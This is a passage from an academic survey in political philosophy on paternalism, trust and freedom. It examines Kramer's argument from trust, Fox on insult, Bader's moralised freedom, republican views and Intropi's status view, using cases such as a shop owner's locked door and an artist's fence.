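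Addiction causes the most trouble, because a ban applies to everyone. In a town where a hundred people take a certain drug, ninety-five might take it sensibly, on the occasional weekend, and five because they are addicted. Kramer's exceptions would allow the state to keep the drug from the five, but if it can do so only by banning the drug, the ninety-five lose it too. The legislators may trust the ninety-five completely and ban the drug only because they have no other way to keep it from the five. They would then not be removing the option from anyone of sound mind in order to stop her harming herself, so under Kramer's argument the ninety-five have no complaint.

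They may have a different complaint, since something they enjoyed has been taken away for the sake of strangers. Kramer's "always wrong" therefore covers fewer laws than it appears to, because many real drug laws have at least some support from people who are thinking of addicts. His position works for a policy plainly meant to protect competent adults from themselves. It helps less with a policy that also protects people who are not competent, unless we can say which aim the policy depends on.

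### Fox on whether the insult is special

Fox denies Shiffrin's claim that paternalists deliver a special insult. Following Stephen Darwall, he distinguishes two kinds of respect. We owe recognition respect equally to everyone who has a certain status, such as being a moral agent. Appraisal respect is admiration for a person's particular merits. Serena Williams deserves more appraisal respect than Fox as a tennis player, but we owe them the same recognition respect. Fox thinks the insult in paternalism is simply a failure of recognition respect, and that people can fail to show this respect in many other ways. A burglar who steals a television also treats its owner as someone whose rights do not count, although the owner will probably be too frightened or angry to think of it as an insult.

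Fox considers the reply that looking after our own welfare is the most important thing we control, so taking this over is worse than taking over anything else. He answers that this would make the insult larger but not different in kind, and that a sufficiently outrageous burglary could be as insulting. Another possible reply is that the paternalist combines a failure of recognition respect with a low appraisal of the person's abilities. But nobody has a moral claim to a high appraisal. If Fox refused to admit that Williams was good at tennis, he would be mistaken and she could think him a fool, but he would not have wronged her.

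This matters for Kramer because trust in someone's judgement looks rather like appraisal. Suppose Ana has been carried home from the last three staff parties. The owner is right to think she is a poor judge of how much to drink, and she cannot demand that he think otherwise. If the argument is to protect her, the state must owe trust to every adult who has a certain minimum of competence, whatever their record. This trust is more like letting all adults vote without an examination than like trusting a friend who has proved reliable. Kramer's talk of deliberative maturity suggests that he has this kind of trust in mind.

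But then it is less clear that trust is the right word. A minister might expect half the population to misuse a drug and keep it legal anyway, because he thinks the choice is theirs. He respects their authority over their own lives but does not seem to trust their judgement. Kramer could reply that, on an account such as Holton's, we can rely on people while having doubts about them, and that the minister relies on citizens by leaving the decision to them. This reply is strained if the minister is also building clinics for people harmed by the drug. It may be better to say that people are owed authority over their own good, and that a state usually shows distrust when it takes that authority away. Rosa Terlazzo has proposed something similar, that treating people as authorities on their own good is a form of recognition respect. Fox accepts that this kind of respect matters, but thinks it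 matters for the familiar reason that denying it to people undermines their standing as equals.

Fox also argues that the paternalist's concern makes the insult milder. Malcolm overrides Angus for Angus's own sake, and so acknowledges that Angus matters, which someone who pushed him aside as an obstacle would not do. Fox thinks Malcolm also has a partial excuse, because people who take seriously a duty to help others will sometimes help when they should not. A burglar who gave the proceeds to the poor might have a partial excuse too, but his victims would be no less insulted, since he did not rob them for their own sake.

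If Fox is right, the owner insulted Ana more by fitting the steel door to protect his money than by locking the drinks cabinet for her sake. But Kramer's argument is about the kind of distrust that led him to lock the cabinet. Anyone who finds that argument persuasive has some reason to expect that a similar one can be made about distrust of a person's honesty.

Being patronised by people who care about us may seem to hurt more, and Fox suggests that this is because we fear for the relationship. Angus may worry that his brother now pities him and that they will never again talk as equals. That is plausible for brothers, but a drug user has no such relationship with the legislature. It is also harder to tell whether a legislature cares. Fox observes that many states have restricted minorities "for their own good" while showing them very little concern, which he prefers to call oppression.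 So whether the insult in a drug law is mild depends on why the legislators passed it, which again raises Cornell's difficulty about collective motives.

None of this shows that Kramer's third premise is false, since Fox agrees that paternalists treat people as less than equals and that the bar for justifying paternalism should be high. But he thinks insults can be fully justified, as when a satirist humiliates an official who deserves it. An insult that is no different in kind from others, and milder than many, is a weak basis for claiming that paternalistic restrictions are *always* wrong.

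### Citizens' trust in the government

Another trust-based argument against paternalism is easy to confuse with Kramer's because both oppose the same laws. *A trust-based argument against paternalism* discusses the idea that a government is justified in restricting people for their own good only if its citizens trust it. Liberal democracies already have some laws that are partly paternalistic, such as those requiring motorcycle helmets. Other societies go much further and restrict people's choice of occupation, where they live and whom they marry, on the ground that this is good for them. The essay examines what could justify the common belief that such restrictions would go too far.

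Trust might matter here because a woman whose government picks her occupation has to rely on officials to know what would suit her and to care about her interests. If she has good reason to doubt either, she has good reason to object, even if the officials happen to choose well. A helmet law requires much less trust, since she can check for herself whether helmets prevent injuries.

Medical ethicists sometimes defend informed consent in a related way, arguing that if doctors deceived or coerced patients, people would stop trusting them and fewer would seek treatment or follow advice. Kevin Vallier argues more broadly that citizens who disagree deeply can sustain trust in one another only if they adhere to a principle of public justification, which requires laws to be justifiable to all reasonable citizens. Tahzib doubts this because he thinks other forms of democratic discussion and decision-making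 could sustain trust too. Disputes like theirs depend partly on evidence about how people behave, whereas Kramer's third premise does not depend on how distrust affects a society.

The two arguments can also lead to different conclusions about the same law. Suppose two countries have the same helmet law, but the transport ministry is widely and rightly trusted in one and notoriously corrupt in the other. Someone who objects to paternalism because citizens cannot trust the government has a complaint only about the second country, and the ministry there could answer it by reforming itself. Kramer objects to the government's distrust of citizens. That objection would apply in both countries if the ministries made the law to protect competent riders from their own choices, however much those riders trusted the ministries.

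## 2018: Bader's case that only permissible options count as freedoms

Kramer's argument protects options that people could use to harm themselves, which many liberals consider a person's own business. The option to rob one's employer is much harder to see that way. In 2018 Bader argued that people's standing as agents gives others no reason to leave them such impermissible options. He also concluded that anyone who thinks freedom matters because of this standing should not count these options as freedoms. Other philosophers had already connected freedom with standing, but they were mainly concerned with who has power over whom.

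### Independence and free status

Kant thought that every human being is born with one right, the right to freedom. By this he meant independence from constraint by another person's choice, as far as everyone else can have the same independence. Arthur Ripstein defended a modern version of this idea in *Force and Freedom* (2009). As Valentini explains in *Kant, Ripstein, and the Circle of Freedom*, Ripstein thinks a person is independent if nobody else decides what purposes her means will serve. If Sam opens a shop next to John's and undercuts him, John may lose most of his customers, but he still decides what to do with what he has. A slave whose master lets him do almost anything is still not independent, because he always needs the master's permission.

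Philip Pettit is the best-known contemporary defender of republicanism, which in this debate means the view that people are free when they are not under anyone else's power. Moen (2023), in *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality*, describes Pettit's test for this freedom, which is that people have enough protection to look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference. The slave with the generous master fails the test. He may get his way by flattering the master, but Pettit does not think flattery can make anyone free.

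Carter and Kramer think they can explain most of this without a new definition of freedom, just as Carter explains threats. Kramer imagines a bully called Barry who will let Ernest eat an apple only after Ernest has curried favour with him. Ernest can't both eat the apple and refuse to curry favour, so Barry has reduced Ernest's overall freedom.

Ripstein's and Pettit's accounts differ from the status view, which is about why it matters that people have options. Ripstein and Pettit are saying what freedom is, and neither thinks it consists in having options. When the shop owner fitted the steel door, he did not use anything of Ana's for his own purposes or gain any new power over her. If he could already sack her on a whim, Pettit would have worried about her just as much when the room was unlocked. Pettit and many other republicans prefer to speak of the freedom of persons rather than of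 choices, though *The freedom of choice and persons in republican theory* (2025) argues that speaking of choices is clearer for most purposes.

Pettit's theory also partly resembles the good-based view because, as Love points out in *The Right to Freedom* (2025), he treats the absence of domination as a goal that institutions should promote. Kant's right to freedom is closer to the status view because each of us must respect it in everyone else. But it covers only actions that are compatible with other people's rights, so it does not include the freedom to rob them.

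### Free, unfree and not free

Bader's account of freedom begins with a person's duties. He says that she is at liberty to do something if she has no duty not to do it. Often other people also owe it to her not to interfere, and then he calls her liberty protected. In *Liberty and justice*, Bader uses these ideas to define three categories:

- A person is *free* to do something if she is at liberty to do it and no constraint that violates her rights prevents her.
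- She is *unfree* to do it if she is at liberty to do it but a constraint that violates her rights prevents her.
- She is *not free* to do it if she is not at liberty to do it.

Suppose Dora visits a neighbour, and he locks her in his study until she promises to stop complaining about his hedge. She has no duty to stay, and he violates her rights by keeping her there, so she is unfree to leave. Now suppose a thief climbs into the study and finds silver in a locked cupboard. He has a duty not to take the silver, so he is not free to take it. But the lock does not make him unfree, because he would have the same duty if the silver were lying on the desk.

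People can also be free to do something they are unable to do. If Dora's neighbour has every right to add a storey to his house, and it blocks her view of the sea, she is still free to look at the sea from her bedroom window, even though she can't see it. Bader also imagines a man who cannot walk, and whose land someone else wrongfully obstructs. The obstruction makes him unfree to walk there, although he could not have done so anyway. On this account, we can make a person unfree to do something even if the option was no use to her, as one would expect on a status view.

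In Ana's case, the steel door is like the thief's locked cupboard. The drinks cabinet is slightly different, because she was presumably at liberty to help herself at a staff party. But the drinks belonged to the owner, and he withdrew his offer by locking them up. Bader distinguishes ending someone's liberty to do something from making her unfree to do it, and the owner only did the first. So neither lock made her unfree.

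Kramer's main conclusion could still hold under this definition. If adults have a right to decide what happens to their own bodies, then someone who prevents an adult from disembowelling herself in order to protect her from her own choice may be violating that right, and Bader could agree that this makes her unfree. The definition is a much bigger problem for an argument based on trust in people's moral commitment, because that argument concerns options nobody has a right to use.

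### From preventing an action to removing the option

Bader thinks how we define freedom should depend on why it matters. A good-based view gives us a reason to count some wrongful options as freedoms, since a theft can make the thief better off. He takes a status view to imply that making someone unfree is wrong in itself. Under a non-moralised definition, it would then be wrong in itself to stop a killing spree. So he thinks a status view has to separate the options we must respect from the rest, and should do so based on what people have a right to do.

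His argument that some options call for no respect is very short and appears in a footnote. We can set it out, with the conclusion he draws from it, as follows:

1. It is right to prevent people from performing some actions, such as murder and torture.
2. If it is right to prevent someone from performing an action, it is right to remove her option by making the action impossible for her.
3. So it is right to remove people's options to murder and torture.
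4. So people's standing as agents gives others no reason to leave them these options.
5. So if freedom is something that we must respect because of people's standing, these options are not freedoms.

Few people would reject the first premise. If a man is about to stab someone and a bystander can safely grab his arm, she should.

The second premise is disputed, and in 2022 Intropi answered Bader with a status view that doesn't rely on it. The premise has some support, since if the bystander may grab the man's arm, it seems she could also have taken the knife out of his bag an hour earlier, which would have been gentler. But she may do these things because he is going to stab someone, whereas Ana is not going to steal anything. The owner may stop Ana if she tries to steal, but it does not obviously follow that he may make it impossible for her to try when she has shown no sign of wanting to.

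Bader could reply that the door either prevents only a theft, which the owner may prevent anyway, or makes no difference to anything Ana does, because she would never have taken the money. This would be convincing if options mattered only because of what people do with them, but on a status view, the reason not to remove an option doesn't depend on what people do with it. A defender of the argument from trust would say that Ana has *more* to complain about if she would never have stolen, because the owner has treated an honest person like a thief.

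There is also a gap between the third step and the fourth, because the reason to leave people an option may be pro tanto. We might be right to remove everyone's option to commit murder simply because the lives saved would far outweigh the reason to leave it open. To fill the gap, Bader needs to show that there is no reason at all to leave it open. He could point out that someone who breaks a lunch date to help a stranger owes her friend an apology, while the bystander owes the man with the knife none. That seems right, but the man was caught in the act, and it is less clear that we would owe nothing to people who had never thought of hurting anyone.

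Bader's conclusion is also limited to measures that remove a wrongful option without violating anyone's rights, as the steel door seems to do. Taking away everyone's knives would prevent some murders, but it would also stop people from cooking, which they have a right to do, so Bader can object to it.

In *Moralizing Liberty* (2018), Bader gives another reason for not counting wrongful options as freedoms. Many liberals accept a presumption of liberty, according to which interfering with others requires justification and leaving them alone does not. Bader argues that only a moralised definition can support this presumption, because freedom matters in itself only on such a definition. On a non-moralised definition, the presumption would require even the bystander who grabs the man's arm to justify herself to him. But she could do this in a few words, so the presumption looks absurd here only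 if we assume that it is hard to satisfy.

### The prisoner who is not unfree

The best-known objection to moralised definitions comes from G. A. Cohen and concerns people imprisoned for crimes they committed. *Against Moralized Freedom* describes a criminal in a cell guarded by men with guns after a fair trial. Most of us would say he is very unfree. But nobody has violated his rights, so on a moralised definition nobody has taken away his freedom. Valentini adds that, on such a view, having to pay a just tax does not make us even a little less free.

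*Against Moralized Freedom* concludes that anyone who accepts a moralised definition must call the prisoner free. Bader argues in *Moralizing Liberty* that this objection fails, and his three categories provide at least part of an answer. If the prisoner has a duty to serve his sentence, he is not at liberty to walk out, so he is *not free* to leave. The only surprising claim is that nobody has made him *unfree* to leave. Bader's position would be more awkward if convicts had no duty to stay in prison but also no right to be released by the state. Then they would be free to leave but unable to, like Dora with her view of the sea.

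Two prisoners may be held in identical conditions, though one is guilty and the police framed the other. On Bader's account, only the innocent man is unfree to go home. A critic will object that "unfree" can't mean this, since the guards couldn't tell which man was unfree without reading the case files. Bader can reply that the difference in guilt matters, because imprisonment wrongs only the innocent man.

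This is partly a dispute about a word, but it also matters whether anything counts against locking up the guilty man. If a fine would protect the public and punish him just as well, most people think the court should fine him instead. Bader could say that needless imprisonment would violate the man's rights. But that raises the question of why he has a right to the lighter sentence, and the obvious explanation, that a fine leaves him free to do more, uses "free" in the non-moralised sense.

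### Moen on whether republican freedom is moralised

Bader accepts that his definition is moralised, but Pettit has repeatedly denied that his own is. On Pettit's view, interference does not make people unfree if they control it themselves. His example is a man who gives a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard and tells her to return it only at 24 hours' notice. When he asks for it back that evening, she refuses. She interferes with him, but on his instructions. Pettit thinks a government can likewise interfere with its citizens without making them unfree, if they have enough control over it to make it act on their common interests.

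Moen argues in *Republicanism and moralised freedom* (2023) that this raises the problem of the prisoner again. As Carter observed, a convicted thief is unlikely to have an interest in going to prison himself, even if he wants other thieves to go there. Pettit says that the thief's wish to be exempt is irrelevant, because people who depend on living in a society cannot expect exemptions from its laws. Moen replies that this is a view about which interests institutions ought to respect, so it belongs to a theory of justice. If Pettit needs that theory to explain why the thief has not become unfree, his definition is moralised.

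Pettit has two main answers. He says that whether interference is controlled is a matter of fact, and that people with very different moral views could agree about it. He also says he does not tell people what interests they should have, since the common interests are ones they actually share. Moen accepts that we might all agree about which interference is controlled, once Pettit has explained what he means. But Pettit used a theory of justice to draw the line, and people can reasonably reject that theory. The theory may also be neutral between different ideas of a good life and still be a moral theory.

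Carter thought that the case of the cupboard, where only one person's wishes are at stake, involved no moral judgement, but Moen disagrees even about this. The man wanted one thing when he handed over the key and another when he asked for it back, and Pettit sides with the earlier wish, which he calls more "stable or authoritative". Moen takes this to be an evaluation of the man's states of mind. His criticism seems stronger in the case of the thief, who never asked anyone to lock him up. The man with the cupboard did give the instruction, and his friend can follow it without judging which of his wishes is better.

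Moen thinks republicans can keep their ideal but should stop treating non-moralised freedom as its rival. He thinks they should use it to say more exactly what they want, which includes protecting people's self-respect. He argues that caring about self-respect commits them to valuing freedom regardless of what it is a freedom to do. If he is right, someone who cares mainly about free status also has a reason to care about options as such, possibly including some that people ought not to take.

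### The charge of circularity

Cohen also made the objection, which Carter shares, that people who use a moralised definition of freedom argue in a circle if they defend property by appealing to freedom. His target was the American libertarian Robert Nozick, who imagined a society that begins with whatever distribution of wealth we think fair. Many people then each pay a little to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, and by the end of the season he is far richer than anyone else. To keep the original distribution, the state would have to keep stopping people from spending their money as they like. Nozick concluded that liberty upsets any such pattern of distribution.

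But a state that protects Chamberlain's fortune also stops people from taking it. Nozick did not count this as a loss of liberty because he thought they had no right to the money. Bader points out that an egalitarian can likewise say that the fans never had a right to make payments that would upset a fair distribution, so they lose no liberty when the state stops them. Each side reaches its conclusion about liberty by assuming its own view of who is entitled to what.

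Bader therefore concedes that moralised freedom cannot serve as a fundamental justification for rights. He thinks it is still useful for classifying cases, and that it is the only kind of freedom that matters in itself. This position seems reasonable, and it means the charge of circularity does not refute him. But he cannot use his definition to show whether Ana had a claim not to be treated as a thief, because that would require a theory of rights.

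The charge is more serious for Ripstein, who wants to derive all our other rights from the right to freedom. Valentini argues that he can't. On Ripstein's account, to be free is to use one's own means for one's own purposes without being subject to anyone else's choice. A person's own means must be those he has a right to, since otherwise the police would violate a thief's right to freedom by taking the stolen goods from him. The right to freedom is then the right to use what we have a right to use, which leaves open what that is. Even the example of Sam and John assumes that shopkeepers are entitled to whatever they can earn by undercutting one another, and many theories of justice deny this.

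Valentini also finds that Ripstein uses "freedom" in a second sense. Ripstein says that rescuing a kidnapper's victim by force coerces the kidnapper, and he follows Kant in treating coercion as a limit on freedom. So he must think that the rescuers limit the kidnapper's freedom, although they violate none of his rights. Valentini suggests that Kantians should speak of a right to a certain amount of freedom, and work out separately what freedom is and how much each person should have.

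Love offers Kantians a different solution. A moralised definition starts with non-interference and uses a separate list of rights to decide which interference counts. Love says Kant's conception is *moral* without being *moralised* in this way, because it starts with a single right, each person's right to direct her own will and nobody else's. Some rights follow directly, such as rights over one's own body. Others, including rights to property, stay indefinite until people settle them together through democratic laws, much as they settle which side of the road to drive on. On this view, citizens would decide whether Sam may undercut John.

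This answers part of Valentini's objection, since Love does not need to rely on an unstated theory of property. But someone could still ask why directing one's own will does not include punching people. Love answers that an attacker violates the victim's right to direct her own will, which includes rights over her own body. This answer assumes that her body is hers to control, not the attacker's. Hardly anyone would object to that assumption, but it is a moral one, and Love accepts that people who use this idea of freedom must share some of Kant's moral commitments.

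### Love's dilemma for non-interference

Love uses the example of assault to compare Kantian freedom with freedom as non-interference. If freedom is non-interference, a law against assault takes some freedom away from people who would like to attack others, and we accept this because we care more about the freedom of their victims. On the Kantian view, nobody has a right to attack anyone, so the law protects the victims' freedom without reducing anyone else's.

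Love then argues that people who define freedom as non-interference face a dilemma. They want a definition that makes no moral assumptions, fits our intuitions about who is free, and can serve as a foundation for moral theory. But if they adjust it to fit our intuitions, they bring in moral assumptions, and freedom can no longer be a foundation. Love thinks this happens even when they count only obstacles for which other people are responsible. Enough people working together could remove almost any obstacle, so theorists have to decide which obstacles to blame on somebody, and Love argues that this is a moral decision.

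Without such adjustments, they are left with something like Carter's view that people are freer the more they can do. On that view, a slave whose master allows him a great deal could be freer than a poor man with no master. Carter accepts that slavery makes people less free only contingently, because of how masters tend to behave. Love thinks this misses the basic point that a slave is unfree simply because he has a master.

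The first half of the dilemma does not matter much in Ana's case, because we can find out who fitted a steel door without a moral theory, though we may need one to decide who is responsible for a famine. The second half is a good objection to anyone who claims that we can learn everything we want to know about freedom by counting options. But someone who holds a status view with a non-moralised definition of freedom need not claim this. She can agree with Love about what is wrong with slavery and still think the owner in Ana's case had some reason to leave the back room unlocked.

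## 2022: Intropi's non-moralised status view

According to Bader, people who value freedom must either treat it as a good and count options to act wrongly as freedoms, or treat it as a matter of people's standing and leave those options out. Intropi (2022), in *Freedom's values*, defends the combination Bader rules out. He thinks people's standing as agents gives others some reason to leave them any option, including the option to steal.

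Intropi sorts out the reasons for valuing freedom before he defines it, while most writers define it first and then ask why it is valuable. Following Ronald Dworkin, he thinks we can best understand disagreements about what freedom is by looking at why people value it.

### Good for whom?

Intropi separates two ways in which freedom might be good for a person, using the case of a monk who cannot open his cell from the inside but is content to spend his life meditating there. If freedom is good only for people who want it, the monk gains nothing when someone unlocks the door. If it is good for people whether or not they want it, as health may be, he gains something even if he never leaves. In *Hybrid Wellbeing and the Value of Freedom*, Intropi later worked with Olsaretti's hybrid account, which falls between these views. On that account, unlocking the door would do nothing for a monk who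 resented it.

One person's freedom can also be good for somebody else. Intropi imagines a jailer who has held a prisoner for a year and would gladly hold him for another, but releases him for the sake of a friend who badly wants him to be free. The release benefits both the prisoner and the friend. Hayek described a benefit of this kind when he wrote that he gained from freedom largely through other people's uses of it, mostly uses he could never have made himself. A patient may owe her recovery to a chemist who was free to pursue an unpromising idea.

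Some people think that freedom also has impersonal value, meaning that it is good apart from any benefit to anyone. Intropi's example is progress. Someone might value humanity's reaching a certain level of science and technology whether or not people are better off for it. People may even be worse off, if they work such long hours on new discoveries that they hardly see their families. On this view, freedom has impersonal value too if it helps bring about progress. Intropi adds that any plausible theory would need rules for weighing such achievements against the sacrifices.

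These are all good-based views. Suppose instead that the monk's cell has always been open and one day a stranger bolts it. Someone with a status view can object to what the stranger did without deciding whether the monk was better off with the door open.

### Promoting freedom and respecting it

Intropi agrees with Bader that we should promote freedom if it matters as a good and respect it if it matters because of people's standing. These two attitudes can conflict. Suppose a town council can open two new footpaths by closing an old one that a retired postman could use but never does. If footpaths matter because of the options they give people, and the new ones are as useful as the old one, the council should go ahead. On a status view, the council still has a reason not to close the old path to the postman, even if the extra options for other people outweigh that reason.

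Intropi explains this with a distinction that Pettit took from Stanley Benn and discussed in 1989. With a value-centred reason, we start from something desirable and look for ways to increase it. With a person-centred reason, we start from how to act towards someone, for instance by not interfering with her, and need not be trying to increase anything.

The two attitudes also differ over money and ability. Bader points out that an option does a person no good unless she can take it, so anyone who wants to promote valuable options must care whether people have the means to use them, as well as whether anyone is in their way. Respecting freedom is less demanding, because we can do it by leaving people alone. But Intropi allows that the reason to promote freedom may run out once people have enough of it, whereas the postman keeps his standing as an agent even if he has plenty of other walks.

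Intropi, like Carter and Kramer, thinks of an option as the physical fact that someone can use certain objects at a certain place and time. On a good-based view, this fact matters because of what it leads to, whereas on Intropi's status view it matters because it reflects a relationship in which people refrain from interfering with one another. Similarly, the owner of a wedding ring values a band of metal because of her relationship with someone else. Intropi borrows this example for a related purpose in *The Symbolic Value of Freedom* (2025).

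### Mildred's fence

Intropi interprets Kramer's argument from trust as a status view, because Kramer objects to how the state treats its citizens and not just to how their lives turn out. He agrees with Kramer that removing one of a person's options so that she won't harm herself shows a lack of trust in her judgement, but people remove options for many other reasons too.

In Intropi's main example, *Quicksand*, an artist named Mildred puts an electric fence around an area of quicksand, solely to make an open-air installation. The fence would kill Noah if he touched it, so it makes walking into the quicksand impossible rather than just deterring him. Walking in would also have killed him. He had no right to do it, but it would not have been wrong.

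Noah had no right to walk in, so Mildred did not violate one. On Bader's definitions she has not made him unfree, because he is still at liberty to walk in and is merely unable to. Kramer would call him unfree whatever Mildred's intentions were, but Mildred has shown no distrust of his judgement and may never have heard of him. If a status view can be grounded only in trust, nobody who holds one can say that anything counted against the fence.

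Perhaps nothing did. Most people would probably admire or dislike the installation without considering that anyone had lost the chance to sink. Intropi does not claim that everyone will share his view of the case, only that the status view can be interpreted in a way that recognises a loss here. But the case raises a problem for Kramer, who thinks that every freedom has content-independent value. If he is right, Noah has lost something of value, and distrust cannot explain what it was.

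### From a loss to a reason

Hurka's point about refusals offers an explanation. Before the fence went up, Noah's staying out of the quicksand depended partly on him, but now he will stay out whatever he decides. The fence has reduced what Kramer calls "the declinatory force of a person's choices".

A landslide that buried the quicksand would have cost Noah the same thing, though, and nobody would have treated him badly. To arrive at a status view, Intropi has to turn the loss into a reason that applies to Mildred. His argument can be set out like this:

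1. It is impersonally good that there are beings who can set ends and act on them, because of those very capacities.
2. So it is also impersonally good that such beings have opportunities to use their capacities.
3. So others have some reason not to take these opportunities away.
4. To remove any option is to take away such an opportunity, because the person can no longer refuse the option.
5. So there is some reason not to remove an option, whatever it is an option to do.

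Intropi describes this value as relational, because it belongs to a relationship in which one person refrains from interfering with another's options, and impersonal, because it does not depend on anyone being better off.

The third step is the weakest. If it is good that agents have opportunities, we seem to have a reason to create more of them, not only to leave existing ones alone. Suppose Mildred could persuade the council to open two other bogs to the public if she fenced off the quicksand. The second step implies that this would be an improvement. The goodness of opportunities therefore can't by itself explain why she would still have a reason not to shut Noah out. Intropi says this reason comes from people's status as agents, not their wellbeing. This separates his view from the idea that freedom is good for people, but not from the idea that it is impersonally good.

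Elsewhere in the paper he reverses the explanation and derives the value of freedom from the reason not to interfere. This seems the better way to defend a status view. We could drop the first two steps and say that an agent's standing gives others a reason not to reduce what depends on her decisions. Many people already believe something like this about the patient whose refusal of treatment a doctor must accept, and they do not believe it because refusals make the world better. But the argument would then assume the reason not to interfere, so anyone who doubted that reason would still need persuading.

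Another difficulty is that the reason would apply to almost everything we do. A man who sits down on a park bench makes it impossible for anyone else to sit in the same spot, so if Intropi is right, he had some reason to remain standing. Intropi can accept this, because he thinks Mildred also has some reason to exercise her own agency by making her installation, and the man has the same kind of reason to sit down. A reason that applies so widely must usually be very slight, and it isn't absurd to think the man had one.

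But then the point about refusal does not explain why Ana should mind the steel door more than a new set of shelves. If the owner put shelves along a wall of the shop, she could no longer stand there, so there would again be one more thing she could not refuse to do. Most people would resent the door and not the shelves, and the obvious explanation is that the owner fitted the door because he did not trust her. Intropi's addition lets a status view cover cases without distrust, such as the owner whose insurers insisted on a door, but it does not replace the argument from trust where distrust is the problem.

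### Options to act wrongly

If, for every option, there is some reason not to remove it, then freedom has a kind of content-independent value. Intropi thinks earlier writers paid too little attention to the difference between this kind and the one Carter usually defended, which depends on options being good for the people who have them. Someone who accepts only Intropi's status version must believe that others have some reason not to take away the freedom to swallow poison, but need not believe that this freedom is good for anybody.

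But she must believe the same about the freedom to commit murder. Intropi quotes Bader, who says in *Moralizing Liberty* that once we count the freedoms to torture, rape and murder as genuine freedoms, it is evident that freedom as such gives us no pro tanto reasons.

Intropi replies that the person's intentions matter. If someone intends to commit murder, the state is obliged to stop him by force, even though this removes his option. But if a person has no intention of acting wrongly, Intropi thinks there is *some* reason not to deprive her of the opportunity to do so. He can therefore resist Bader's move from preventing an action to removing the option, because there is no wrong to prevent when the person doesn't intend one.

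He develops this reply within what Rawls called ideal theory, in which philosophers assume that everyone complies with the requirements of morality and justice and then ask how such people should live together. People usually justify locks by the thefts they prevent, so setting theft aside lets us see whether anything counts against a lock. Critics can still fairly ask how much this shows about towns where people do steal.

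Intropi thinks two things give the owner some reason not to fit the steel door. The first is again about refusal. While the back room was unlocked, the money was still there every evening partly because Ana chose to act honestly. With the door in place, it would be there whether she was honest or not, so on Intropi's view her refusal to steal would no longer make a difference to what happens.

The other is about trust. Leaving people able to act wrongly can be part of how we recognise them as moral agents, who understand that moral principles are binding on them. Intropi thinks that refraining from interference in this way helps to establish a relationship of trust between people committed to acting morally. Suppose four families live on the same landing and have never locked their doors. Each could rob the others, and each relies on the others not to. If one family fits a lock because they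 have begun to doubt the people opposite, the neighbours are right to think that something has changed between them, even if none of them ever wanted to go in.

This takes the argument beyond Kramer's, from trust in people's judgement to trust in their moral commitment. A man could think his neighbours are hopeless at managing their own affairs and still leave his door unlocked because he is sure they would never steal.

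Intropi says that the point holds only "to the extent that" we can understand non-interference as part of expressing recognition. Often we cannot. The owner may have left the back room unlocked for ten years because he never got round to calling a locksmith. What people express by leaving a door open or closed also depends on local habits. Nobody in a large city takes offence at a neighbour's front door lock. In *The Symbolic Value of Freedom*, Intropi discusses Scanlon's similar view that where people normally choose their own spouses, it is demeaning if a person's parents choose for her, since this suggests that she is not a competent adult. In a society where parents usually arrange marriages, she would have much less reason to mind on that ground.

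So the point about trust can apply to any option, including the freedom to steal as much as the freedom to take hallucinogens, but it does not cover every way of removing an option. Intropi has to rely on the point about refusal for cases such as a door that the insurers required or a fence that an artist put up.

Intropi's claim about trust is also weaker than the claim that the owner insulted Ana. He argues that we help build trust by leaving options open. It does not follow that we treat someone as untrustworthy whenever we close one, since we might neither trust nor distrust her. And if the aim is simply more trust in the world, a lock might sometimes serve it better. After a quarrel about missing parcels, for example, the four families might get on better with locked doors. To keep this a status view, he would need to say that we have reason to recognise each person as a moral agent,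 and that trust tends to follow from this recognition.

Bader accepts that immoral options can be good for people even though there is no reason to respect them. He could therefore agree that Ana's honesty meant more when the room was unlocked, and that she is slightly worse off now, but still deny that her standing gave the owner any reason to leave it unlocked. He and Intropi disagree about whether losing the chance to refuse only harms her or also counts as a reason in deciding how to treat her, and Intropi's argument needed more support on this point.

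### How much Intropi claims

Intropi concludes that if people are motivated to act morally, they have a pro tanto reason not to remove one another's options, including options to act wrongly, and that this reason belongs in the correct moral theory. He does not say that anyone has a right to these options. If Ana had a right to be able to enter the back room, the owner would have a duty to leave it open. On Intropi's view, the owner has only a reason to leave it open, which other reasons can outweigh.

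People often have a reason not to do something even when no one can demand that they refrain. A man who wants to paint his house lime green has some reason not to if the woman opposite would hate it, but she cannot demand another colour, because the house is his. Intropi's argument alone does not show that Ana can demand anything either. The reason he identifies could count against fitting the steel door even if fitting it did not wrong her.

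It is less clear what Intropi should say about someone who does intend to commit murder. He defines the status version of content-independent value as a reason against interfering with *any* freedom, whatever its content. Taken literally, this implies that a bystander who grabs an attacker's arm has some reason not to, though a far stronger reason to do it. Bader thinks this is evidently false. Intropi could say instead that the reason lapses when someone forms the intention to kill. That fits his arguments better, because an attacker is not refusing to attack, and we can hardly recognise his commitment to acting rightly as he abandons it. But then whether there is a reason to leave an option open would depend on the person who has the option, even if not on what the option is.

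### Only other people can make us unfree

The definition of freedom comes last because Intropi derives it from the status view. If freedom matters because people have reason not to interfere with one another, then only people can do the kind of damage that matters. A snowdrift across a doorway can be a great nuisance, but it does not disrespect anyone. Intropi concludes that someone who holds a status view has reason to say that an obstacle makes a person unfree only if other people are in some relevant sense responsible for it.

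Some philosophers, including Kramer, think an obstacle makes someone unfree as long as another person caused it, while others, including David Miller, require that someone be morally responsible for it. Huseynli (2024), in *Bivalent Social Freedom*, tries to resolve this dispute by interpreting moral responsibility as answerability, on which we are answerable for all our actions because they reflect our judgements about what is worth doing. Mildred would then be answerable for Noah's unfreedom even if she never thought about him, since her fence reflects what she thought worth doing with the land.

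Philosophers also disagree about whether a person can be free to do something she is unable to do. Philippe Van Parijs gives the example of someone whose lungs or limbs would give out before he had swum across a lake, though nobody would stop him from trying. Van Parijs, Amartya Sen and Kramer say that he is not free to swim across, because freedom requires ability. Steiner disagrees. He thinks that for any action, a person is either free or unfree to do it, and that only other people can make her unfree. Since nobody is preventing the swimmer, Steiner concludes that he is free. Kramer remarks that Steiner "classifies mere inabilities as freedoms".

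Kramer accepts that only people can make us unfree but still requires ability for freedom, so he can say that the swimmer is neither free nor unfree. Intropi therefore gives a further argument for Steiner's position. If the value of freedom lies in the absence of human interference, then a swimmer with whom nobody is interfering already has everything that a status view gives us reason to respect, so we may as well call him free.

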